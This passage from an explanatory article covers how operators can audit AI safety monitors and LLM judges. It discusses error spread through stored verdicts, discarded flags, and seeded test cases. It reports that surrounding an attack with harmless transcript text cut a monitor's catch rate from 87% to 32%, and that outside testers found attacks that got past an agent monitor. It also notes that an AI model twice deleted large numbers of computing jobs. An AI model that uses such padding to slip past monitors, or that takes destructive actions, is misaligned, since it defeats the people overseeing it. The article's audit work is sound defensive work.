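With four later comments and a rise of 10 percentage points, R is 0.4 and each original error becomes about 1.7 errors. With ten later comments, R is 1 and the errors keep spreading until somebody corrects the store or similar comments stop arriving. These numbers are invented, but a rise of 10 points is plausible for a judge that follows labels, since reversing every label in Yao and colleagues' store moved DeepSeek's decisions by 25 points. Errors would be much less likely to spread this way through the largest models Yao and colleagues tested, which did not follow the labels.

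Checking verdicts before storing them slows the spread of errors. If people correct the errors in half of the verdicts, R falls by half. An R of 1 becomes 0.5, which means two errors in total for each original one, counting the original. Checkers should decide before they see the judge's verdict, or they may just approve it.

Wrong verdicts also affect later reviews through the agent. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, OpenAI passes the reason to the agent and tells it to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's next actions depend on that denial and appear in the reviewer's next transcript, so clearing the reviewer's history does not remove all effects of its earlier verdicts. The harm from a wrong denial is usually small, since Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. A wrong approval may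 be worse, because the action goes ahead and the reviewer may later treat it as evidence that the user permits such actions.

By contrast, when the second stage discards a flag, the human reviewers never learn of it. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic's first monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it focused on more dangerous behaviour.

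### An audit

An operator can start by judging a random sample of past items again in fresh contexts. Rerunning the original prompts too shows how many of the changed verdicts are noise. The sample should include items that the judge passed, because auditing only flagged items can't reveal misses. Even so, a random sample is better at revealing unstable verdicts than missed harm. In the invented pipeline, the first screen passed about 99,000 transcripts, ten of them harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain no harmful ones.

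An operator can make human reading more productive by sending people a model's least confident verdicts. Hu found that this lowered the error rate among the remaining verdicts for every model tested, although the improvement was much larger for some models than for others. The operator can also send people the items on which the fresh and original verdicts disagree. But people also need to read some items that no model has selected. For its monitoring of training and its automated tests of behaviour, Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not depend on a model's scores.

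The next step is to reorder material whose meaning doesn't depend on its order, such as demonstrations, precedents and the other items in a batch. An agent's actions have to stay in sequence, but a tester can put harmless material around them. On a hard set of 20 cases, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% with no added text, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript came before the attack, and 32% when another 200,000 tokens came after it. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic because its real monitor runs repeatedly during a transcript.

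The operator can measure misses by inserting known harmful cases into ordinary traffic. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic to test the second stage, which surfaced four. With only five cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. Telling a 90% catch rate from an 80% one takes about 200 cases in each condition. Ideally, each session contains no more than one inserted case, so that the test does not itself create a run of violations, and all inserted cases are kept out of the store of precedents.

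Seeded cases also expose failures unrelated to order. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes safety classifiers that did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. An operator who sees no alarms may conclude that there is nothing to find, but if a known harmful case triggers no alarm, the operator can tell immediately that something is broken.

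The seeded cases should appear early in some sessions and late in others. Flag rates on ordinary traffic are harder to interpret, because an agent may take more risks late in a task. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the block rate of auto mode, the automated monitor, stayed flat. This is good evidence that the monitor's performance on obvious dangers does not decline, but its decisions on close calls could still depend on position. The testers' decline is also a reason to put seeded cases in the human reviewers' queue. Trębacz and colleagues list approval rates, user overrides and frequently flagged commands among the measures for OpenAI's production monitoring, but they do not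 list a review's position in the session.

The operator needs to repeat all of these tests when changing the model, the policy, the demonstrations, the search program or the number of items in a batch. Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, and Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one caught. In its offline pipeline, Anthropic regularly updated the second-stage filters without checking how many harmful transcripts the new versions would discard.
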